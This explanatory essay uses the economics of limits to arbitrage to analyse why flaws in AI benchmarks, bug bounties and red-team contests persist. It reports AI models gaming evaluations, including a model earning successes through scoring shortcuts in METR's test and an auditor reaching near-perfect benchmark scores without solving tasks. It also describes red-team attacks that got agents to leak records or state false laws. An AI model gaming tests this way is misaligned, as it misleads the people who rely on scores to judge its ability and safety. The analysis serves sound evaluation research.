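# Why flaws in AI evaluations persist when they are easy to exploit, and how to make finding them pay

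## Three ways of testing AI, and what can happen to a known flaw

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do or how safely it behaves. Companies that build AI models evaluate their own products, and universities, government institutes and specialist firms also run evaluations. Much of this work falls under three standing arrangements, or evaluation regimes, each with its own rules, payers, testers and readers. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, used to compare models. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for valid reports of flaws. Red teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a system fail to find its weaknesses. Outsiders do it in public contests or under contract.

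Evaluation results influence large decisions. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside assessments are among the inputs to its decisions about releasing models. Benchmark scores also guide which models people choose and where investors put money, as Wang, Li and colleagues noted in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026). Regulators have started to use benchmarks too. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) lists several provisions of the EU AI Act that rely on them, including the rules for deciding which general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk". It also cites an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on a single benchmark, which gives some idea of what a good score is worth.

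### How a benchmark produces a score

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) introduced HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short programming problems. It is now too easy to separate the best models, but it is simple enough to follow from end to end. One problem gives the model the first line of a Python function called incr_list, a one-line description (return the list with every element increased by 1) and two worked examples, including [1, 2, 3] becoming [2, 3, 4]. The model writes the rest of the function.

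The finished function then goes to the harness, the software that runs a model on a benchmark and computes its score. The harness runs the function in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where bad code can do little damage, and checks its output against unit tests, which are inputs with known correct answers. HumanEval has an average of 7.7 tests per problem. If the function passes them all, the problem counts as solved without anyone reading the code.

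The headline score is the share of problems solved, but that share depends on how many tries the model gets. Chen and colleagues used a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. They drew n attempts at each problem (200 in their case), counted the c correct ones, and averaged this quantity over all the problems:

$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the chance that k attempts, picked at random from the n, are all wrong. With k = 1 the whole expression reduces to c/n, the plain success rate. Codex, the OpenAI model under test, solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt at each and 70.2% with a hundred. A reader who doesn't know how many attempts a score allows could badly misjudge the model.

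Newer benchmarks follow the same plan but often test agents, meaning models that use tools and act over many steps. The result then depends on the prompts, tools and memory around the model as well as on the model itself, a point that OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) makes at length. (OpenAI uses "harness" for that surrounding equipment alone; here the word also covers the scoring code.)

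### How a bug bounty handles a report

A bug bounty produces reports rather than a score, and most of its rules concern what happens to those reports. Companies often run their bounties through a platform such as Bugcrowd, whose customer guide describes the process. A finder (a person, team or automated tool that looks for flaws) submits a report. A Bugcrowd engineer then triages the report, which means checking, ranking and routing it. The engineer checks that the flaw is real, can be reproduced by following the finder's steps, falls within the programme's scope and is not a duplicate. A report that passes these checks gets a priority from P1 (critical) to P5 (informational, and unpaid).

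The customer then reviews the report, ideally within five days, and accepts it if willing to fix the flaw and pay for the finding. The customer pays after accepting the report and usually fixes the flaw days or weeks later. Bugcrowd recommends offering more than $20,000 for a critical flaw and reminds customers that they pay only for findings they have validated and accepted.

The *Post-Submission Guide* from HackerOne, another bounty platform, describes the same process for the finder. Triage typically takes two to four business days, the company's own review takes another four to ten days, and the money arrives about two weeks after submission. The flaw must be previously unknown. The finder must get the company's approval before publishing any details, even if the company closed the report as a duplicate or not applicable.

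AI developers have adapted this model to faults that are not ordinary security holes. OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty in March. It covers, for example, cases where an attacker's text hijacks a user's AI agent, if the attack works at least half the time. It excludes general jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. OpenAI handles some of those through private programmes. Its programme for biological risks offers $50,000 for a jailbreak that defeats the whole biosafety challenge, but only to accepted applicants who have signed a non-disclosure agreement (OpenAI, 2026). The company's highest bug bounty reward, for exceptional critical flaws, is now nearly $172,000, according to *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026).

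### How red-team contests and contracts work

Whereas a bounty program takes reports as they come in, a contest has many people look for flaws in chosen targets over a few weeks. One example is the *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, which the AI security company Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025. Its sponsors were the UK AI Security Institute (a government body), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Entrants tried to make anonymous AI agents in simulated workplaces break their rules, for instance by leaking a patient's records. Automated judges ruled on each attempt immediately, and entrants could appeal to human experts from the institute.

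The prize pool was $171,800. Half of it, $86,000, went to the people who broke the most behaviours on the most models, and another $45,000 was to be shared in proportion to successful breaks. Smaller sums rewarded first breaks, newcomers, and examples of agents refusing harmless requests. Participants had to keep their successes private until 30 days after the competition ended.

Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, of which over 62,000 succeeded. All 22 models failed repeatedly. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes how the organisers then built a new benchmark from 4,700 of the successful attacks, so the results of one kind of testing can be used to create another. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds of such contests between late 2025 and August 2026, and *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn,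 2026) puts the prize money for the October relaunch at $300,000.

Work under contract is smaller and more private. OpenAI gives selected outside organisations early versions of a model, sometimes with fewer safeguards, and they test it with their own methods. The testers sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. It offers to pay them but never makes payment depend on the results. OpenAI calls this third-party assessment and uses "red teaming" only for stress tests of particular safeguards, but the two are similar enough in who pays and who controls the findings that this section treats them together.

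### Who takes part, and what they want

All three regimes have the same five roles. The developer builds the AI system. The maintainer keeps the test or the reporting channel working. The finder looks for flaws, the funder pays, and the reader uses the result. The wants in the table below are partly inferred from the rules, since few participants state them.

| Role | Benchmark | Bug bounty | Red-team contest or contract |
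|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | A high score, and an honest signal of where the model is weak | News of serious flaws before attackers find them | News of weaknesses, ideally before release, without leaks |
| Maintainer | Wide use of the benchmark, with manageable upkeep | Few weak or duplicate reports | Rulings that entrants and sponsors accept |
| Finder | Credit, usually through a publication | Money, a quick answer and a short form | Prizes, rank or a job interview in a contest; a fee and the right to publish under contract |
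| Funder | Progress on a research question, or a useful yardstick | Valid, new findings at a reasonable price | Many findings from one budget, or an assessment that others will believe |
| Reader | A score that predicts how the model will perform | Mainly the developer, who wants enough detail to make a repair | Evidence for a release decision, or data for research |

One organisation often holds several roles. In a company's own bug bounty, the developer is also the funder and the main reader, and it decides whether a report earns anything. Even people who want the same flaw repaired can have conflicting needs. For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations about reporting AI flaws. Finders asked for simple forms, while recipients asked for the detail they need for triage.

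### Two kinds of flaw

The word "flaw" can mean a defect in a test, which lets a result differ from what the test should measure, or a defect in the AI system, which testing should have found. People often confuse the two. Longpre and colleagues use the second sense, defining a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow a system to violate a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects.

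The incr_list problem can illustrate both kinds of defect. Suppose a model writes a function that adds 1 correctly to positive numbers but fails on negative ones. A tendency to write such functions is a defect in the model. If none of the unit tests contains a negative number, the harness will mark the function correct, which is a defect in the test. The benchmark's maintainer can fix the test by adding a case with a negative number, but only the model's developer can fix the model.

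HumanEval let wrong programs pass. A later version, HumanEval+, adds roughly 764 tests to each problem, and *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) credits these with substantially reducing false passes. Test suites can also reject working solutions, so that a model scores lower than it should, and the review of earlier audits in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) includes examples. Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, makes a test measure memory instead of skill, even when nothing is wrong with its tasks or code.

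Some cases involve both kinds at once. METR, a research group that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, first estimated about 13 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Human reviewers then found that the model had earned some of its successes by exploiting shortcuts in the tasks or the scoring. OpenAI reports that the estimate fell to about 6 hours without those successes. The shortcuts were defects in the test, but a model's readiness to take them may well be a defect in the model, which closing the shortcuts would not remove.

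### Three fates of a known flaw

Even after somebody learns of a flaw, nobody may exploit or fix it. In that case, the results stay about as good as they were.

The flaw may instead lead to gaming, which means using it to get a better result without the ability or safety that the result should show. The developer need not be dishonest. In METR's test, the model took the shortcuts itself, and a company that never reviewed the runs could have published the higher figure in good faith. When the flaw is a defect in a deployed system, the person secretly using it may be an attacker, who has good reason not to tell the developer. Gaming is hard for readers to notice because a high score looks the same whether it comes from skill or from a flaw in the scoring.

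Someone may instead report the flaw and prompt a correction. This may be a repair, withdrawal or public discounting of the test, or a repair of the faulty system. Getting a correction can take persistence. One contest at DEF CON, a large hacking convention, asked entrants to find flaws in a language model called OLMo that were missing from its model card, a public summary of what the model does well and badly. In CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, the winner describes getting the model to summarise laws that do not exist. The first report contained eight successful prompts, but the judges wanted twenty, so the winner wrote twelve more and submitted again. The model card then gained a warning that the model might accidentally give professional advice, which corrected the public description of the model without repairing the model itself.

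Many reports do not get that far. Longpre and colleagues found that researchers often did not know where to send a report. The team also saw little evidence that developers share reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw. If a report stalls, the flaw can still be used for gaming, and at least one more person knows about it.

Flaws in AI evaluations can be easy to exploit, yet correction is rare or late. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (2026) argues that an agent may find it easier to break a benchmark's environment than to do the task. Wang and colleagues built an automated auditor that got near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular agent benchmarks without solving a single task. Wrong prices can last even in financial markets, where traders can profit by correcting them. In arbitrage, traders buy what is too cheap and sell what is too expensive, and their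 trades push prices toward their true value.

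## Why wrong prices survive in financial markets

Economists use the term "limits to arbitrage" for the costs, risks and funding constraints that stop traders from correcting wrong prices. In textbook arbitrage, a trader buys and sells identical assets at the same moment, so he needs no capital, takes no risk and collects the price difference at once. If such trades were common, a wrong price would last only until somebody noticed it, but Shleifer and Vishny (1997) argued in *The Limits of Arbitrage* that almost no real trade is like this.

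Their first example is close to the textbook case. A futures contract is an agreement to deliver something at a set price on a later date. Contracts for German government bonds with a face value of DM250,000 traded in both London and Frankfurt. The two contracts differed slightly, but suppose they were identical and cost DM240,000 in London and DM245,000 in Frankfurt. A trader buys in London, sells in Frankfurt and deposits DM6,500 with the two exchanges as security. If both prices then move to DM242,500, the trader collects DM2,500 from each exchange and gets the deposit back.

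But the Frankfurt price might first rise to DM250,000. The trader would still be right about the error, which would have doubled, but the Frankfurt exchange would require DM5,000 to cover the loss so far. A trader who can't find the money has to close the position at a loss, even though holding it until the prices meet would have made a profit.

This matters because in practice a few specialists do most arbitrage, with money from banks, endowments and wealthy individuals who don't really understand the trades. If millions of people each bet a small sum against every wrong price, none of them would run short, but Shleifer and Vishny argue that those people lack the knowledge. When the gap between London and Frankfurt widens, the specialists' investors see only that their manager has lost money. They may withdraw some of their funds just when the trade has become more profitable.

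### A model of trading with other people's money

Shleifer and Vishny built a small model of this problem, with one asset and three dates. The asset's true value is $V$. At date 3 everyone learns $V$ and the price equals it, so a trader who buys below $V$ and can hold until then is certain to profit. They chose this assumption to favor arbitrage. It removes long-run risk from the trade, so any failure to correct the price must have another cause.

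The model has three groups. Noise traders are people whose demand does not follow the asset's true value $V$, and here they are too pessimistic. Specialist traders know $V$ and buy when the price is below it. Investors give the specialists money but know neither $V$ nor how the specialists trade.

At date $t$ the noise traders spend $V - S_t$ on the asset, where $S_t$ measures their pessimism. The specialists manage funds of $F_1$ at date 1 and spend $D_1$ of them. There is exactly one unit of the asset for sale, so its price is simply all the money that people spend on it:

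$$p_1 = V - S_1 + D_1$$

At date 2 the noise traders may come to their senses, in which case the price returns to $V$. With probability $q$, however, their pessimism deepens, so that $S_2$ is larger than $S_1$. The specialists then spend everything they have, $F_2$, because the price is sure to recover at date 3:

$$p_2 = V - S_2 + F_2$$

The specialists never have enough money to close the gap completely. How close they get depends on $F_2$, which in turn depends on how investors react to the date 2 price. If the specialists put all their funds into the asset at date 1, then

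$$F_2 = F_1\left(a\,\frac{p_2}{p_1} + 1 - a\right)$$

The ratio $p_2/p_1$ is the return on the specialists' trade, and $a$ measures how strongly investors respond to it. If the price does not change, funds stay the same. If $a = 1$, funds shrink by exactly what the trade lost. If $a$ is greater than 1, investors also withdraw money after a loss, so a 10% loss shrinks the funds by 12% when $a = 1.2$. This is performance-based funding, which rises or falls with recent results regardless of the prospects of the work.

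Withdrawing money after a loss is reasonable if managers differ a lot in ability, because an outsider can't tell whether the loss was due to chance, to noise traders becoming more mistaken, or to a bad manager. If investors knew their manager was good, they would take the same loss as a sign that better returns were coming.

### A worked example

Shleifer and Vishny use the values $V = 1$, $F_1 = 0.2$, $a = 1.2$, $S_1 = 0.3$ and $S_2 = 0.4$. The specialists invest all their funds at date 1, so the price is $1 - 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.9$.

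Then pessimism deepens. The new price depends on the specialists' funds, and their funds depend on the new price, so the two equations have to be solved together:

$$p_2 = 1 - 0.4 + 0.2\left(1.2 \times \frac{p_2}{0.9} - 0.2\right)$$

The solution is $p_2 = 0.7636$, and funds fall to $F_2 = 0.1636$. If someone had restored the funds to 0.2, the price would have been $1 - 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.8$. The table adds the middle case, in which investors neither replace the losses nor withdraw money.

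| | Date 1 | Date 2, funds replenished | Date 2, losses not replaced ($a = 1$) | Date 2, investors withdraw ($a = 1.2$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.771 | 0.764 |
| Specialists' funds | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.171 | 0.164 |
| Units they hold | 0.222 | 0.25 | 0.222 | 0.214 |
| Profit from buying now and holding to date 3 | 11% | 25% | 30% | 31% |

The main result is in the last column. The profit on offer has almost tripled since date 1, but the specialists own fewer units because they had to sell some to pay the investors who were leaving. Specialists end up with fewer units whenever they start out fully invested, pessimism deepens and $a$ is greater than 1. The price also becomes more sensitive to pessimism. In the example, each further 0.01 of pessimism lowers the price by about 0.014, compared with 0.01 if funds were replenished.

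With these numbers, most of the difference between 0.8 and 0.764 arises because nobody replaces the specialists' losses. Withdrawals account for only a small part of it, though a larger $a$ would increase their share.

Specialists anticipate this danger and invest everything at date 1 only if $q$ is below 0.35. If $q$ is 0.5, they spend 0.1743 and hold some cash back, so fear of a later loss makes the first price worse, at 0.8743 instead of 0.9. The cash helps at date 2, when the price falls only to 0.7766 and these cautious specialists buy more units instead of selling. The finding that specialists retreat from the best bargains therefore applies to those who have already committed nearly all their money. Shleifer and Vishny also do not claim that performance-based funding always makes markets worse, because if prices recover in steps, early gains bring in new money, which could speed up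 the rest of the correction.

Shleifer and Vishny argue that wrong prices can survive even if investors take time to withdraw, because lenders often demand repayment at once. Traders from other markets can't easily step in, because they lack the experience and reputation to raise money for this one. In their example, many funds that specialised in cheap stocks bought American bank shares heavily as they fell in 1990–1991. The shares kept falling, the funds lost most of their money and had to sell, and many had closed by the time prices recovered.

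### Funds that investors cannot leave quickly

If withdrawals do this harm, funds with patient investors should recover better after a bad year. Hombert and Thesmar (2014) tested this in *Overcoming limits of arbitrage* on hedge funds, private investment funds that do much of the world's arbitrage. Some hedge funds have a lock-up, typically a year during which new investors can't withdraw their money. Many allow withdrawals only on fixed dates and after a notice period. The data covered 1994 to 2007 and contained 4,426 fund-years, where a fund-year is one fund observed for one year.

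After a year in which funds returned less than three-month US Treasury bills, investors withdrew 13.4% of assets from funds that were easy to leave and 9.6% from funds whose notice and redemption periods added up to at least three months. Such a year lowered the next year's return by 3.9 percentage points in the easy-to-leave funds but raised it by 1.4 points in the restricted funds. The restrictions made no clear difference after very good years, as one would expect if they work by preventing withdrawals.

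This is good evidence for the model but not proof, because funds choose their own terms. In Hombert and Thesmar's version of the model, funds have to accept lower fees to get patient investors, and the funds that do so trade in markets where prices can go furthest wrong. Some of the protected funds' better recovery may therefore come from the bigger bargains in those markets. The gap mostly held up after controlling for each fund's age, size and strategy, although for lock-ups alone it was no longer statistically significant.

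Strong protection against withdrawals is also uncommon. The average dollar in these funds was locked in for only three months. Shleifer and Vishny had suggested a reason: an investor who can't leave may be stuck with a bad manager for years.

### Which markets attract arbitrage

Shleifer and Vishny expected skilled traders to prefer markets where they can value an asset with some confidence and profit from that knowledge quickly. As informal evidence, they observed that professional arbitrage was common in bonds and currencies and much rarer in shares. A bond's future payments are almost certain, so a trader can work out what it should cost relative to another bond. Currency traders make their largest bets when a central bank is holding an exchange rate at a level the market wouldn't support, which makes the error easy to see. The value of a company is harder to calculate and can take years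 to show up in its share price.

How soon a trade makes money matters because a trader's reputation may depend on the next year or two. Shares that are cheap relative to a company's earnings or assets have historically done better than fashionable, expensive ones. But a portfolio of the cheap shares had only about a 60% chance of beating the S&P 500 index over one year, compared with a much higher chance over five. A manager whose clients review results every year might sensibly pass up these shares. A newcomer has even more reason to do so, since investors react more strongly to a young fund's results. Established funds are more likely to still have money to invest when the bargains are best.

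### Trading costs and short selling

Overpricing is harder to exploit than underpricing. Anyone who thinks an asset is too cheap can buy it, but profiting from one that is too expensive usually requires short selling, which means borrowing the asset, selling it and hoping to buy it back later for less. The trader has to put up money as security and often pays the lender a fee.

*Limits of Arbitrage* (Gromb and Vayanos, 2010) retells the case of 3Com, a technology company that sold a small part of Palm, its handheld computer business, to the public in March 2000. 3Com also announced that its shareholders would get 1.525 Palm shares for each 3Com share they held before the end of the year, so a 3Com share should have cost at least 1.525 times as much as a Palm share. Palm closed its first day at $95.06, which implied a minimum of about $145 for 3Com, but 3Com closed at $81.81. At those prices,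 the rest of 3Com's business was worth minus $22 billion. Simple arithmetic was enough to spot the mistake, but it lasted about two months because borrowing Palm shares was too expensive for traders to profit from correcting it.

Gromb and Vayanos put this together with risk in a single formula. Suppose that outside investors want to buy $u$ units of an asset for reasons unrelated to its value, and that traders have to sell short to supply them. The price will be

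$$p = \bar{d} + \alpha\sigma^2(1-\rho^2)u + c$$

where $\bar{d}$ is the payoff that traders expect from the asset and $c$ is the cost of selling one unit short. The middle term is the traders' reward for taking risk. It grows with their dislike of risk, $\alpha$, and with the variance of the payoff, $\sigma^2$. It shrinks if they can offset the risk with a second asset whose payoff has a correlation of $\rho$ with the first. When the two assets are identical, $\rho$ is 1 and the risk disappears, but the price is still too high by exactly $c$. Pushing it any lower would cost traders more than they gained.

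From 2005 to 2007, American regulators lifted a restriction on short sales for every third stock, ranked by trading volume, in a broad index, which let researchers test the effect of short-selling limits. Chu, Hirshleifer and Ma (2017), in *The Causal Effect of Limits to Arbitrage on Asset Pricing Anomalies*, looked at 11 well-known anomalies, patterns that predict returns in ways standard theories of risk can't explain. A trader exploits an anomaly by buying the stocks that look cheap by its measure and selling short the ones that look expensive. Lifting the restriction cut the return on such trades by 0.72 percentage points a month, and the whole effect came from the expensive stocks. Publicity around the experiment seems unlikely to explain the result, because it should also have drawn traders to the chosen stocks on the Nasdaq exchange, where the old restriction had been weak and Chu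 and colleagues found no significant effect.

Ordinary trading costs also help wrong prices survive, because a pattern can be real and still be unprofitable to correct. Chen and Velikov, in *Zeroing In on the Expected Returns of Anomalies*, estimated that after these costs the average of 204 anomalies has returned only about 0.04% a month since 2005. That estimate excludes the fees for borrowing shares, which average roughly 0.1% to 0.2% a month. Muravyev, Pearson and Pollet (2025), in *Anomalies and Their Short-Sale Costs*, found that 162 anomalies returned an average of 0.14% a month before borrowing fees and -0.01% after them.

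### Waiting for other traders

Traders may delay betting against a wrong price even when together they have enough money to correct it. *Synchronization risk and delayed arbitrage* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2002) models a market in which no single trader can move the price, which corrects only once enough of them have acted. Traders learn about the error one after another, and none of them knows whether they heard early or late. Betting against the error costs money for as long as the bet stays open, so traders don't want to act long before the others, but if they wait too long they miss the profit.

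A trader's best plan is usually to wait a while, so an error can persist after every trader has learned of it. The delay is longer when bets are expensive to keep open or when news of the error spreads slowly, and shorter when the error is large. Abreu and Brunnermeier also conclude that it doesn't pay to research facts that other traders ignore, even important ones, because the price won't move until others act on them.

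Waiting is even more tempting when an overpriced asset keeps rising. *Bubbles and Crashes* (Abreu and Brunnermeier, 2003) shows that well-informed traders may hold on to such an asset and try to sell just before the crash. News can then have a much larger effect than its content warrants, because it helps traders sell at the same time.

Two hedge funds from the internet boom show that investors can be hurt both by buying overvalued stocks and by avoiding them. Stanley Druckenmiller, who ran the $8.2 billion Quantum Fund, knew that technology stocks were overvalued but expected the boom to last longer. He resigned in April 2000 after heavy losses. The manager of the Tiger Fund had refused to buy technology stocks, and his fund closed because its returns couldn't keep up with those of the stocks he had avoided.

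### Ideas that a financier can steal

A trader who is short of money may not be able to raise it from a backer who understands the trade. In *Financial Relationships and the Limits to Arbitrage*, Kondo and Papanikolaou explain that a backer who can judge a trading idea can also use it, and that no court can protect the idea. In their model, a trader with little capital can reveal a mispricing to a bank and ask for funds. If the two will never deal again, the bank refuses and makes the trade itself. When the mispricing is large relative to the trader's own capital, the bank's competing trades halve the trader's profit. The trader does better to keep quiet and make a small trade alone.

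A bank that hopes for repeat business has a reason not to steal traders' ideas, since traders will avoid it once it has. But the business it would lose depends on how good future ideas will be on average, while the gain from stealing depends on the idea in front of it. Reputation therefore protects ordinary ideas but not the very best ones, which stay secret and underfunded. Competition among banks makes this worse by lowering the profits from future business, so each bank has less to lose by stealing.

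In Shleifer and Vishny's account, traders run short of money because their investors know too little, whereas here the problem is that the bank knows too much. Both accounts can be true of different backers.

### Why well-known errors last

Shleifer and Vishny raised, and partly accepted, the objection that a famous mispricing ought to attract enough traders to remove it. Once a pattern is public, many people can each make a small bet on it. Investors can also compare their manager with others who use the same strategy, and be more patient when all of them are losing. The theory therefore fits new and difficult opportunities better than familiar ones. But Shleifer and Vishny argued that understanding spreads slowly, and that investors act on a pattern only long after it becomes public, especially if the profits are irregular and take years to arrive.

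Later evidence supports both the objection and the reply. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff examined 97 variables that published studies had found to predict stock returns. Returns from trading on these variables were 26% lower outside the original studies' samples and 58% lower after publication. The first drop suggests that some of the original findings were partly luck, and McLean and Pontiff attribute the further drop to traders who had learned from the research. Publication removed much of the error, but a substantial part of the returns remained. They were higher in portfolios concentrated in stocks that are hard to trade and carry risks specific to one company, where arbitrage is most costly.

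## Applying the theory to AI evaluation: the flaw finder's costs and rewards

A benchmark score is like a price in that people rely on it because they can't easily check what it represents. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) calls a model's capabilities a credence good, meaning something whose quality buyers can't assess for themselves, and treats scores as the stand-in buyers use. It also describes capital flowing toward high scorers, which gives developers more reason to chase scores. An inflated score can therefore attract money that should have gone to a better model, much as an overpriced share can attract money that should have gone to a better company.

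The theory of limits to arbitrage may help explain why inflated scores last. The comparison between markets and AI evaluation is an argument rather than an established finding, and some parts of it fit much better than others.

### Matching the parts

| In the market | In AI evaluation | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Price | A score, or a public claim that a system is safe | Well: both are public and both guide spending |
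| True value | The model's real ability or safety | Partly: nobody ever gets a final reading of it |
| Arbitrageur | Finder | Partly: both need skill, time and money, but a finder has nothing to trade |
| Noise traders | Readers who take scores at face value | Partly: many readers are sceptical |
| Investors | Employers and grant-makers who pay for the finder's time | Fairly well: both judge mainly by results |

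Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, give a formula that makes the link between score and ability precise. They write a model's score as

$$s = q + \xi + \frac{\epsilon}{v}$$

where $q$ is the model's true quality, $\xi$ is a predictable bias, $\epsilon$ is random noise and $v$ is the validity of the benchmark. A more valid benchmark has less noise, but the bias remains. Contamination and gaming can both add to $\xi$, which is the closest thing here to a wrong price.

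Readers of benchmark scores are less gullible than the label "noise trader" suggests. For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks at work or decided against them. Academics generally accepted a better score as progress, but people who worked on products or policy often found scores inadequate for important decisions. A low score could rule out a model, but a high score did not guarantee its use. Some teams built their own tests.

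But their doubts do little to correct the public score. An investor who thinks a share is overpriced can lower its price by selling it, but a company that distrusts a benchmark and builds a private one doesn't change the public score.

### Where the comparison fails

The biggest difference is that a profitable arbitrage trade also corrects the price, while a developer who profits from a scoring flaw pushes the score further from the model's real ability. Someone who wants the flaw corrected can't do it alone, as a trader can, but has to report it and rely on somebody else, usually the maintainer, to act on the report.

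Finders also can't sell a score short, because, unlike Palm shares, which were expensive to borrow, a benchmark score can't be borrowed at all. A finder who knows that a score is too high can publish the fact and may gain some reputation, but has no standard way to make money when the score falls.

As with prices in markets, scores that are too low are easier to correct than scores that are too high, because the developer of an underrated model gains from correcting them. For example, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out on a computer's command line. Eleven of the 28 had already appeared in a corrected version that Z.ai, a model developer, published. The largest changes came from repairing tests that had rejected valid solutions, which raised pass rates on five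 tasks from at most 15% to over 50%.

AI evaluation also has no equivalent of date 3 in Shleifer and Vishny's model, when everyone learns what the asset is worth. Dave and colleagues built this into a computer simulation of the evaluation business, in which no company, funder or regulator ever sees an AI model's real capabilities. Someone who correctly identified a flaw there could therefore never be proved right. Published scores in the simulation also never fall, because the team assumed that developers report their best result so far.

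Some flaws are easier to prove. Wang and colleagues, who built the automated benchmark auditor, observed that findings, unlike scores, are hard to verify, so they told the auditor to get the highest score it could without doing the tasks. A near-perfect score from a program that has solved nothing proves there is a flaw, even if nobody knows any model's true ability.

### When looking for a flaw pays

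These differences leave the central idea of the theory intact: correction depends on people with the skill to see an error, and they will do the work only if they expect it to be worth their while. For a finder, that requirement can take the form of a participation condition:

$$f \cdot a \cdot (1-d) \cdot R + B > c + L$$

The terms are:

- $f$, the chance that a search finds a flaw
- $a$, the chance that the recipient accepts a report of it
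- $d$, the chance that somebody else reported it first
- $R$, the award
- $B$, the value of the reputation that the finder expects to gain
- $c$, the cost of searching and reporting
- $L$, the expected legal and career cost, such as a lawsuit or an offended employer

Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, used a simpler version, in which a finder's expected payoff is the chance of finding the next bug multiplied by its reward. They noted that search costs should be subtracted from this payoff but left them out because their data contained no good measure of them.

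Their data came from 35 public bounty programmes on HackerOne. The rate of discovery fell roughly in proportion to $1/t^{0.4}$, where $t$ is the time since a programme's launch, so the rate after ten weeks was about 40% of the rate after one. Bugs found later earned more on average, but the reward $R$ rose more slowly than the chance of finding a bug, $f$, fell, and finders moved on to newer programmes.

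Finders also respond to the size of the award. In July 2024 Google raised its bug bounty payments, by up to 200% for the most serious class of bug. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) found that the company then received more reports of high-value bugs. Experienced finders shifted their attention to these bugs, and the higher awards attracted skilled newcomers.

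### An illustrative example

Invented numbers can show how the terms work together. Suppose a finder spends a 40-hour week on a search and values the time at $60 an hour, so $c$ is $2,400. Let $f$ be 0.2, $a$ be 0.6, $d$ be 0.3 and $R$ be $10,000, and ignore reputation and legal risk for now. The expected award is

$$0.2 \times 0.6 \times 0.7 \times \$10{,}000 = \$840$$

The finder loses $1,560 on an average search. To break even, the award would have to be about $28,600.

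Now suppose an automated tool cuts the cost of the search to $220. With everything else unchanged, the finder makes $620 on average. But other people can buy the same tool, and as they start searching, more reports are duplicates. If $d$ rises to 0.9, the expected award falls to $120 and the finder again loses money on average.

| | Search by hand | Automated, few rivals | Automated, many rivals |
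|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of search | $2,400 | $220 | $220 |
| Chance of a duplicate | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Expected award | $840 | $840 | $120 |
| Average gain or loss | −$1,560 | +$620 | −$100 |
| Award needed to break even | about $28,600 | about $2,600 | about $18,300 |

A crowded search is bad for finders but not necessarily for the evaluation, since a report can only be a duplicate if somebody has already reported the flaw. In the example, new finders would have reason to keep joining until $d$ reached about 0.82. So an easily found flaw with a decent award should get reported, even if most people looking for it earn nothing. If an easily found flaw persists, the more likely reasons are that nobody pays for reports of it or that nobody acts on them.

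When searching is easy, reports can also overwhelm the recipient. In October 2026 Google temporarily stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its reward programme for open-source software. *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a sharp rise in automated submissions, many of which Google considered invalid. The suspension reduced $a$ to zero for all product vulnerability reports to the programme, however good the finder was. In the example, automated search with few rivals stops paying once $a$ drops below about 0.16.

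A finder's income would be irregular, which is not visible in an average. Each search in the example has an 8.4% chance of earning an award, so after ten searches, or ten weeks of full-time work by hand, a finder has a 42% chance of having earned nothing. An employer who sees ten weeks without a result can't easily tell bad luck from lack of skill, and may end the project for the same reason that investors abandon a good trader after a loss. Unlike a trade, which becomes more profitable as the price gap widens, the eleventh search is no more promising after ten empty ones.

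### Working for reputation

People who look for flaws in benchmarks usually work for credit, so $R$ is zero and the condition becomes $B > c + L$. There is some evidence that $B$ is small. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that machine learning conferences have no official way to publish refutations of earlier papers. They describe a researcher who found that a new training method had looked good only because its authors had set up the rival method badly. The researcher thought the field would not value a paper about this and wrote up the finding only on Twitter. In another example, a published critique of a well-known paper had 2% as many citations as the paper.

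Junior researchers may have the most to lose. Schaeffer and colleagues write that those who can't reproduce a famous lab's results can face unfair criticism and begin to doubt themselves. They acknowledge that some of their evidence is anecdotal. The evidence also concerns research papers in general more than benchmarks, and it comes from people who have published many critiques, which shows that such a career is possible. $B$ may be larger and $L$ smaller for finders with an established reputation than for a doctoral student with the same finding.

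### Hard to profit from, or working well?

A benchmark can be unsound even if no finder is making money or a name by attacking it. A distinction drawn by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and human reasoning, helps explain why. He calls a system inexploitable if people can't get more of some resource, such as money, by outthinking everyone else in it. He calls it adequate if it achieves what people want from it at a reasonable cost. A system can easily be inexploitable without being adequate.

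House prices are one of his examples. If enough optimists believe that prices in a town can only rise, they will bid them up to foolish levels. Well-informed outsiders can refuse to buy, but they can't sell the houses short, so they can't profit from correcting the prices even though the error is predictable.

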